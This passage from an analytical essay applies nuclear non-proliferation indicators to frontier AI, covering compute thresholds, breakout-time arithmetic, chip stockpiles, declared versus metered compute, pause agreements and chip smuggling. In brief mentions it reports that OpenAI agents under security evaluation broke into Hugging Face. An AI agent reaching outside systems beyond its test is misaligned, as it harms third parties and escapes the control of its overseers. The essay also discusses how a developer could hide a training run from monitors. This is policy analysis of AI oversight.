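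An error of 6 per cent matters little when measuring how fast a company is moving, but it could hide a dangerous project. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In a year they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and 6 per cent of that is nearly 8 × 10^25, enough for a major model. More importantly, these categories do not distinguish a dangerous model from a better one. In nuclear terms, this is like counting all enrichment as weapon work. That may be defensible if any large improvement could be dangerous, but it loses the sixth indicator's main advantage, which is that peaceful programmes do not show it.

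### Where AI falls on two dimensions of dual use

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) compares how hard dual-use technologies are to police on two dimensions taken from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The harder this is, the more an inspector needs to see. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces. The more widespread it is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector could learn, and the less willing a government will be to allow inspections.

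| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Arms control so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and nuclear fuel plants | Low: the same plants serve both purposes | Low: mainly electricity and deterrence | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Long-range missiles in silos | High: silos look unlike space-launch sites | Low: few uses apart from attack | Limits that satellites could verify |
| Modern biotechnology | Low: the same organisms and equipment | High in the civilian economy | A ban without effective verification |
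| Frontier compute | Low: the same chips train and serve models | High and rising | No treaty comparable to the NPT |

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. Deployment had made the military use visible, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections and the two governments agreed on limits. Nothing comparable has happened to AI chips, and commercial pressure favours hardware that can switch between jobs.

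Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are about as hard to tell apart as those of AI, yet governments accept inspectors in their fuel plants. One reason is that an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or banks. An inspector with full access to a large data centre might learn a great deal about all of them. This makes the commercial cloud harder to inspect than an enrichment plant, even if telling training from inference were technically only as hard as telling civilian from military enrichment.

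Katzke and Futerman accept that, for these reasons, arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. It would also be separate from the economy until it succeeded. Governments could keep the training site apart from computers that serve the armed forces, so that inspectors of one would learn little about the other.

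The paper also argues that verification need not be very accurate. If racing is dangerous even for the winner, each government would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In the paper's example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the probability that the other state is holding back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth. With those payoffs, a government would need only slight reassurance. The result depends heavily on how bad the government thinks winning would be. If racing alone were worth 9, p would have to exceed one half, and if it were worth more than 10, no reassurance would be enough.

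The claim about scale is weaker than it looks, because satellites can find a very large data centre but can't show what it is for. Companies build such centres for customers, and commercial developers now have ordinary reasons to build even the biggest ones, though in December 2024 it may have been reasonable to think that only a superintelligence project would need them. Several developers also say openly that they expect their ordinary work to lead to superintelligence. A project inside a commercial cloud would therefore not stand out, although a government project on an isolated site still would.

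Katzke and Futerman concede part of this in a footnote. They say control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over several sites, or if better algorithms made the run much smaller. The second is already happening.

### How far compute resembles uranium

Klyman and Piliero accept one fortunate similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, that both depend on finite physical inputs. Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced model requires advanced chips. The similarity holds for a developer that trains its own frontier model but not for someone who copies a finished one. Klyman and Piliero note that models just one generation behind the best are often free to download.

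The AI Frontiers article goes further and says that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that its owners can keep others from getting. Chips come closest, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese firms have strong reasons to catch up, and slightly older technology is still very effective.

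This objection is fair about the long run but too strong about the present. Uranium is not very excludable either. The Pakistan-based network of A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology on the black market, and several countries learned to enrich despite export controls. The controls raised the cost and slowed them down, and the article expects roughly the same of controls on chips. Partial control can be enough for an observer, as opposed to a government trying to stop a programme, because purchases that have to pass through a few suppliers leave records, even if some buyers get round those suppliers.

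A more serious difference is that better algorithms can substitute for chips, with no known limit comparable to the one physics sets on how little material a bomb needs. An inspector can therefore work out the maximum number of weapons from the kilograms of uranium, but a maximum based on a count of chips stops being valid whenever someone improves the training method.

Chips are also reusable. The uranium in a bomb is missing from the civil stock, so an inspector can find the gap by comparing the books with the inventory. A chip used for two months to train a dangerous model is still in its rack afterwards and can be used to serve customers again, so counting chips would not reveal the training. An inspector would need records, made at the time, of what the chips were running, which is why Dean and Larsen's proposal starts with a log of jobs instead of an inventory.

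The comparison of chips with centrifuges survives these objections best, since both give their owner a capacity that several purposes could explain.

### The size of a training run as a substitute

Since nobody can define a dangerous model precisely, regulators have used the size of a model's training run instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger runs have produced more capable models, and that many of the new capabilities, such as automated hacking, can cause harm. A developer knows the size of a run before it begins, so the rule can apply before the model exists. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models with systemic risk, and an American export framework, since withdrawn, used 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

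These training thresholds resemble the IAEA's estimate of the material needed for a first bomb, but they are less stable because they reflect what models of a certain size could do when the rule was written. The IAEA's figure comes from the physics of a chain reaction and changes little.

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that weaken the connection further. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

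IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives further detail from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, it described a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the July 2026 Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

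Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures, since they suggest that it trains more efficiently than its rivals. McCandlish admits that the company cannot see other developers' data. But he expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models and to affect Anthropic more than it affects most competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

"Most" leaves room for important exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26. He guesses that one of those models, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, reproducing it would still take 10^26. Another user concluded more narrowly that covert projects have become easier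 than planners assumed, so a monitored pause could not last as long.

That conclusion seems right, more because of how fast efficiency is improving than because of any one model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about fifteen months. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more models that are harmless. Even with the threshold fixed at 10^25, Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

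Measuring capability directly would avoid some of this. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models, without assuming that more compute means more ability. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers should not pass agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is less useful for finding dangerous models because it ignores the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Both measures require running the model, so outsiders have to rely on the developer for any model that is not public.

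A training threshold is therefore useful for deciding which developers should answer questions. It does not identify dangerous work as the Iranian list does, because developers exceed it in the ordinary course of business, and a smaller run may still produce something dangerous.

### What would carry the harm

Carlson's seventh indicator works because missiles are expensive and hard to explain. He acknowledges that a truck, a fishing boat or a shipping container could carry a nuclear weapon, but thinks only terrorists would be interested in using them this way. A state that wants to deter its enemies needs delivery that is reliable and difficult to intercept, and ballistic missiles are better at this than aircraft. Because of their cost and limited accuracy, they make most sense with a highly destructive warhead. Carlson uses the limits in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control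 arrangement, as a rough guide. These are a range over 300 kilometres and a payload over 500 kilograms. A state that exceeds them may only want to launch satellites, but he considers this grounds for suspicion, especially alongside weapon work or safeguards violations.

Public release is the most obvious way for a dangerous model to reach people who would misuse it. Klyman and Piliero stress that once a developer has published the weights, it can do very little to stop them spreading. Selling access through a website gives the developer more control, since it can watch for misuse and close accounts. But public release is poor evidence of hedging, because a company that wanted to keep a dangerous capability for itself would have strong reason not to publish it. Companies release models to win customers or build a following among programmers, and a reckless release would suggest carelessness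 more than a hidden plan.

A model can also do harm without leaving the company. A developer can use it to design new models, and if people lost control of it, they would probably do so first on the developer's own machines. Internal use has no equivalent of a missile program that an outsider could notice. The closest evidence would be an increase in internal inference, a figure that usually only the company has.

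Agents with access to tools are closer to a delivery system. They can run programs, use accounts and act over many steps without a person approving each one, so a model that knows how to break into a computer can actually do it. Tools are also standard in commercial products, so their presence alone can't be treated as a warning sign. It would be more informative to know whether an agent has standing access to outside networks, who can stop it, and whether it can obtain more computing capacity by itself. An observer should ask about test systems as well as products, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached an outside company during an evaluation, with no release involved.

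Military integration is the closest match to a missile programme. Connecting a model to targeting or command systems requires special engineering, security approval and a government customer, and some of this appears in contracts and budgets. But according to the AI Frontiers article, the most common military uses will probably be tools that help people make decisions, which are not weapons. A contract for planning supply routes is little evidence about mass harm, and defence work in general is better considered under a developer's motives. The strongest sign would be an effort to let a model operate destructive systems without a person in the loop.

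Delivery is a much weaker indicator for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state has to build missiles and, for most purposes, test them in the open, whereas a harmful model can use the existing internet.

### Models that a company keeps to itself

Some finished models never reach the public, or reach it only after a long delay. In a reply, Nesov refers to several unreleased models in Kaplan's published chart of pretraining loss and speculates that the strongest may be a candidate for Anthropic's next top product. Withholding such a model could be the responsible choice, but a developer could also do it to keep a dangerous capability in reserve.

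The nuclear comparison is slightly misleading here. A hedging state has not yet built its weapon, and other governments estimate its breakout time, meaning how long it would need to build one. A company with a finished dangerous model, even an unreleased one, is more like a state with a completed weapon in storage. It only has to decide whether and how to use the model, so its breakout time could be as short as the time it takes to give the model a task.

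Withholding a model is, by itself, almost useless as evidence of intent. A company might withhold a model because it is cautious and cannot make the model safe, or because it wants sole use of it. It might also be waiting for cheaper chips, finishing its tests or preventing competitors from copying the model's answers.

Internal use is more informative. If a developer considers a model too dangerous for customers, one would expect it to limit what its own staff and agents can do with it. A company that withholds the model from everyone else but runs it on thousands of chips to speed up its research gets most of the strategic benefit and avoids outside scrutiny. This doesn't prove hedging, because some of that research could be aimed at making the model safe. But the company would have to explain why it treats its own use differently, and others could check that explanation.

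A developer has already offered some of the necessary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The same measures, applied separately to each unreleased model, would show whether the company had really set that model aside. Company-wide totals would not show this, because heavy use of a secret model could be hidden in the general figure for research.

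Labs usually keep the compute behind their models secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, so secrecy about an unreleased model is weak evidence of hedging. A hedging company would have much more reason than a cautious one to avoid telling an independent evaluator that the model exists, what it can do and what would have to change before release. Disclosure would let others prepare for the capability or demand limits on it.

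## Computing capacity and chip stocks beyond commercial need

When a developer keeps its models private, an observer can still ask whether the company has more compute than its business needs. Carlson's first two indicators apply the same test to a state's enrichment and reprocessing plants and its stocks of nuclear material. Both depend on knowing what the civil programme needs, and an AI developer's commercial needs are much harder to establish.

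### How capacity and stocks set breakout time

An enrichment plant's capacity determines how fast a state could make bomb material, and the state's stock of enriched uranium reflects how much of the work is already done. Both are expressed using the separative work unit, which measures the effort of splitting uranium into a part richer in uranium-235 and a part poorer in it. If x is the share of uranium-235, each kilogram has a "value" of (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)). The separative work is the total value of the product and the waste minus the value of what went in. Making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

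The million-unit plant in Carlson's two-day estimate would have 200 times the capacity that the 2015 agreement allowed, so the agreement left Iran about 5,000 units a year. At that rate, the required 4,800 units would take just under 12 months. The larger plant would produce them in less than two days. Both results are close to Carlson's, so his breakout times are essentially the work required divided by the capacity.

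A stock of enriched uranium shortens the time further. Carlson's figures of 70 per cent for uranium enriched to 5 per cent, and 90 per cent for uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, match the shares of separative work already done. If the million-unit plant started with 5 per cent uranium, it would have only about 1,400 units left to do, which would take half a day plus the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. This is why Carlson's examples of a suspicious stockpile include reactor-grade uranium kept as gas beyond actual fuel needs. He also lists surplus separated plutonium, and highly enriched uranium that a state claims to need for future submarines.

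Need can also be judged by economics. A state can buy enrichment on the international market, and Carlson thinks few national plants could compete with that on cost, because a plant has to supply about 20 reactors to pay for itself. The established suppliers, Urenco and Tenex, are careful about who they supply with plants, and they provide them only as a "black box", without sharing the technology. A state with four reactors that builds its own enrichment plant has turned down a cheaper option, and other governments can reasonably ask why.

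### What would be left after customers and research

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to subtract the compute its customers and ordinary research use from all the compute it owns or has under contract, and any remainder would need an explanation.

The starting figure is now roughly known for the largest developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates it in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from financial filings, a study of major data centres and companies' statements about electrical power. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second.

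| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Commercial clouds account for much of the uncertainty. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes both companies using Google's Gemini models and outsiders renting chips. OpenAI's total excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these chips would add around 25 per cent to the total. OpenAI shares in the revenue from them but does not operate them, so it is debatable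 whose capacity they are.

Serving customers takes roughly half or less of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and training, with research taking a higher share the year before. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) draws on the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers, or about 27 per cent of that cost. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also puts the customers' share at less than a third.

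Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than the total in either of the other two accounts. That figure probably includes costs that the others leave out. Anyone doing this subtraction from press reports could be wrong by billions of dollars.

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining $6.5 billion or so is ordinary research. Finished products are a poor guide because most research compute never goes into them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a partial breakdown that Anthropic published for one week in July 2026. Safety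 work took about 6 per cent of its research compute, and research carried out by AI took about 12 per cent.

The second of those figures would matter most to someone worried about runaway self-improvement, but for Anthropic it is ordinary business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan. If "ordinary research" means whatever a developer normally does, subtracting it removes some of the work the indicator should detect.

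### Why commercial need is a weak test

A power reactor needs the same amount of enrichment whatever its electricity sells for, but the compute an AI developer needs to serve its customers has no fixed relation to its revenue. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high. An observer who assumed that customers' compute needs grew in line with revenue would have overestimated that growth about sixfold.

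The ratio also differs between companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference to earn $6 billion between August and December 2025, or about 67 cents for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about 15 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. Differences in time period, prices, accounting and the number of free users could explain much of the gap. But outsiders have no agreed figure for how many chips a billion dollars of AI revenue requires, so "beyond commercial need" has no fixed meaning.

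Developers also have to commit to computing capacity before they know how much customers will buy. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Other readings of the filing range from up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $800 billion (Mowshowitz). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. By Carlson's standard of *demonstrated* civil requirements, nearly all of this capacity is surplus.

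Yet waiting for proven demand would have been a bad commercial decision. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, and says the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. Its compute spending was also growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Other large developers behave similarly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the biggest are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. A government that built enrichment capacity on this schedule would be building it for reactors that nobody had ordered.

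Unmet customer demand doesn't prove that a company has no chips beyond its commercial need, because it may be using chips for other purposes. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, but in the same half-year Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research. Stanciuc's *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, ahead of customers of its Azure cloud. Limiting paying customers while using chips internally can look suspicious, though both companies probably did so because they expected their own projects to earn more in the long run.

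A developer can also rent out surplus compute. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and then rented all of it to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and that Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, which also covers part of a second site. An observer who had flagged Colossus 1 as more than xAI's customers needed would have been right about the surplus but wrong to treat it as a sign of hedging. A state could also try to sell surplus enrichment capacity, but reactor operators already have established suppliers. Finding customers for surplus compute seems easier, since the hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

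Building capacity instead of buying it is also not a meaningful indicator for a large AI developer. It suggests hedging in a small nuclear programme because buying enrichment is cheaper. Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, but at its scale this may well save money. The change still matters to an observer because a cloud company holds a separate record of what Anthropic uses while it rents, and that record might not exist for Anthropic's own sites.

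### Chips that are not yet running

The most literal counterpart of a uranium stockpile is a store of chips that nobody has switched on, and large stores of this kind exist. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) attributes Amazon's idle stock to a shortage of electricity at its data centres. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes an allegation that Amazon receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some sites are not ready for it.

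Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running across the industry, a gap of four to eight million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than four million. Delays in delivery and installation can account for the whole gap, so an observer would have to detect a secret reserve the size of a leading developer's fleet against a normal backlog that is larger.

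Forecasts of how many chips a company should have are no more reliable. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian report on a *Guardian* investigation, says that internal documents showed Microsoft with 2.2 million AI chips in operation, half of what experts had forecast. It is more likely that the experts were wrong or many of the chips were late than that Microsoft was hiding chips, but anyone who trusted the forecast would have concluded that it was hiding about two million.

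Stored chips are also a poor way to keep an option open. Enriched uranium will be as useful in ten years as it is today, but new AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a stockpile loses value quickly. The chips also cannot be used without electricity to run them. A stockpile would be stronger evidence of hedging if the company had electricity available and customers waiting, because it would then be giving up a lot of money by leaving the chips idle.

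### An illustrative breakout calculation

Dividing the work required by the available capacity gives a breakout time for compute, as it does for uranium. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, and a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but achieving 40 per cent of that in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the training in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the developer diverts only a tenth of the chips, training takes about 289 days.

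| Fleet | Whole fleet | One tenth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 29 days | 289 days |
| One gigawatt, at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power (about 917,000) | 3.2 days | 32 days |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 (1.9 gigawatts, about 1.74 million) | 40 hours | 17 days |
| The same fleet after another fourfold increase | 10 hours | 4 days |

These numbers are illustrative, because the compute needed for a dangerous model is unknown and falling. If 10^25 were enough, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. The last row assumes that OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. Epoch AI thinks growth at about that rate is likely.

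OpenAI's whole fleet would take about as long as Carlson's million-unit plant, but a company is unlikely to use all its chips this way because its products would stop working. The right-hand column is more worrying, because customers might mistake the loss of a tenth of the chips for 17 days for a period of heavy demand. A developer could probably avoid affecting customers at all, since the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research in 2025 could do the same run in a little over three days. The company would then not need to divert chips in the nuclear sense, only to choose a different project for chips it already uses for training.

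### What the calculation leaves out

A fleet of 10,000 chips has plenty of memory for a training run of 10^26 operations. By common rules of thumb, a run of that size suits a model of roughly 900 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or around 15 terabytes, which fits across fewer than 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Working memory for the calculations adds to the total, but it still fits within the fleet.

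Networking could matter much more. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, and a fleet of 1.9 gigawatts is spread over many sites with slower links between them. If the slower links cut useful output from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, OpenAI's 40 hours would become almost seven days. A tenth of the fleet would lose less output, since its 174,000 or so chips could fit on one campus. Amazon's site in Indiana held around 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025. The smaller diversion is therefore more realistic on technical grounds as well.

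The same rules of thumb imply about 18 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data. Leading developers already have datasets this large for their products. A specialised dangerous capability, such as biological design, might depend on a much smaller dataset that is harder to get, and extra chips would not supply it.

Know-how is probably the most important limit. A project starting from nothing might need 10^27 operations in all, if the final run uses a tenth of the research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024. A secret tenth of OpenAI's fleet would take about five and a half months to perform them. But a hedging developer would not start from nothing, and it could do its experiments openly as product research, so only the last run would have to be secret. Epoch AI also points out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the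 original cost. The shorter times in the table are therefore more accurate for an established developer.

### Comparing declared use with metered use

Nobody can say how much compute a developer ought to need, so an observer would do better to check whether the developer's declared use matches its measured use. The developer would declare its chip-hours by purpose, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal, and someone else would measure the total from the cloud company's bills or the electricity supply. A difference between the two totals would be useful evidence because it does not depend on a judgment about what is commercially sensible.

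A single gap between a company's computing capacity and its declared use would prove little. Chips fail, operators keep some free for busy hours, and software can record a job under the wrong project. Gaps with these causes should vary in size and direction, and engineers should be able to explain the large ones. A similar shortfall in declared use every month is harder to explain innocently, especially if the company has already had a chance to correct its records.

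The measurements would have to be much better than current outside estimates. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for OpenAI's fleet is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide, over five times the 174,000 that a 10 per cent diversion would involve. Even with good meters, a small percentage error could hide a major training run. Five per cent of OpenAI's fleet, running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage error can cover enough plutonium for several bombs. An agreement should therefore set the permitted gap as a fixed number of operations, so that it becomes a smaller percentage of the total as a fleet grows.

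Anthropic's plan to publish how it divides its compute, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures, would supply part of the declaration. The published breakdown for July covers eight days. If a secret run could take two or three weeks, a company that declared only one week per quarter could fit the run between the declared weeks, so the declarations would have to be continuous.

Prices provide a little evidence about undeclared uses of compute. When compute is scarce, such uses are expensive, so a company that turns away paying customers to do work it will not describe has some reason to value that work highly. The reason may simply be that it has a product it wants to keep from competitors. An auditor bound to secrecy could check that explanation without revealing the product.

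### Why capacity built during a pause shortens the warning

All these calculations take the size of the fleet as given, but fleets grow even when AI models stop improving. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this growth would affect an agreement between two countries to stop improving their AI. Gan had in mind proposals such as one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

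The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Each month the follower gains *a* + δG, where *a* is the progress from its own research, G is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes by learning from the leader. Gan sets δ at 10.6 per cent, so learning from the leader initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the capacity to do research, so that capacity doubles once a year.

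If the leader stops and the follower keeps going, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If both sides stop, as agreed, but keep installing chips for their customers, the gap stays the same, but a follower that later cheats can close it faster. It would need 8.61 months if it started cheating after one year and 5.74 months if it started after two. Compute grows sixteenfold and research capacity fourfold over those two years, but the catch-up time falls by only about half because more chips don't help the follower learn from the leader faster.

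Gan uses these catch-up times to estimate how long both countries would keep the agreement voluntarily. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the agreement is worth to it. In his main example, the agreement is worth keeping while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, which is the case until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up sooner, in 4.4 months at the outset and in 1.22 months after two years.

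The dates should not be taken as forecasts, because Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose how much the two countries value winning and avoiding catastrophe. He also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. Yet in his calibration, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the end of the race first, at month 39.6. The agreement's time limit matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

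The window shrinks under much weaker assumptions. It does so whenever extra compute speeds up research and the fleet keeps growing while the models don't improve. An inspector who needs ten months to discover cheating would be in time at the start of Gan's pause but too late a year into it. Under Carlson's first indicator, then, new capacity can shorten the warning even when customers plainly need every chip, just as an enrichment plant with a convincing economic case remains a risk.

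A pause might therefore need to limit the growth of fleets as well as training. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its initial catch-up time, whereas halving what it learns from the leader adds 2.9. But slower growth would matter more as the pause went on. With growth halved, research capacity after two years would be what it otherwise is after one, so the catch-up time would still be at least 8.6 months instead of 5.74. Customers would lose out, because their own demand for AI would presumably keep rising.

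### Whether model weights are the real stockpile

Chips resemble centrifuges, as Sastry and colleagues argue, because they do the work. A model's weights resemble enriched uranium, which is useful to a hedging state because it stores work already done. Suppose that a developer has used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model for ordinary commercial reasons, and that another 10^25 operations of a different kind of training would make it dangerous. The developer has then done 90 per cent of the computation needed for a dangerous model, just as enriching uranium to just under 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. On 100,000 chips, the remaining training would take three days, compared with 29 days for training the dangerous model from scratch.

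In this respect weights are the better analogue, and a breakout estimate that assumes training from scratch could be far too long. But weights fit Carlson's second indicator poorly, because it depends on quantity. A 900-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copies cost almost nothing, and a developer saves many versions of a model as it trains, so no number of copies exceeds commercial need. An inspector also cannot detect stolen weights by checking an inventory, since a thief leaves the original behind.

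A declaration of weights would have to cover what each model can do and how close it is to being dangerous. The developer might list every large model it holds, including unfinished ones, with the compute that went into each. An undeclared model would be a more serious finding than a surplus of chips, just as undeclared nuclear material is more serious than a large plant. Finding an undeclared model would normally take a search of the company's storage or a tip from an employee.

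Chips become important again once a dangerous model is finished, because they determine how many copies can run, whereas a centrifuge plays no part in setting off a bomb. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. A large inference fleet that looks entirely civilian during training could therefore multiply the harm afterwards, with no change to the hardware.

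Carlson warns that a state may obtain fissile material from abroad, by legitimate transfer, on the black market or by theft, instead of making it. Model weights are much easier to obtain in these ways, and an observer comparing the recipient's chips with its customers' demand might see no surplus.

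## Illicit procurement of chips and model technology

Carlson's third indicator is illicit procurement of nuclear material, equipment or technology, which he regards as a strong sign of undeclared nuclear activities. A civil programme has little reason to risk disgrace this way, because it can buy reactor fuel openly.

A state that wants its own enrichment plant will find the specialised parts harder to get, because the main suppliers belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members apply common export rules and may refuse to sell. If they refuse, the state can still import enriched fuel to generate electricity. If it then gets the parts illegally, it probably wants the plant for something other than electricity.

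The inference is much weaker when a buyer has an ordinary need and no lawful way to meet it. Iraq was under United Nations sanctions when it tried to buy aluminium tubes, so it had to be secretive even if the tubes were only for rockets. That secrecy helped mislead American analysts. Chinese AI companies are in a similar position, because American law keeps them from freely buying the best chips.

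### Front companies and dummy servers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the best-documented smuggling case, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker in March 2026. The charges are still allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final customer and bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. It allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in spring 2025.

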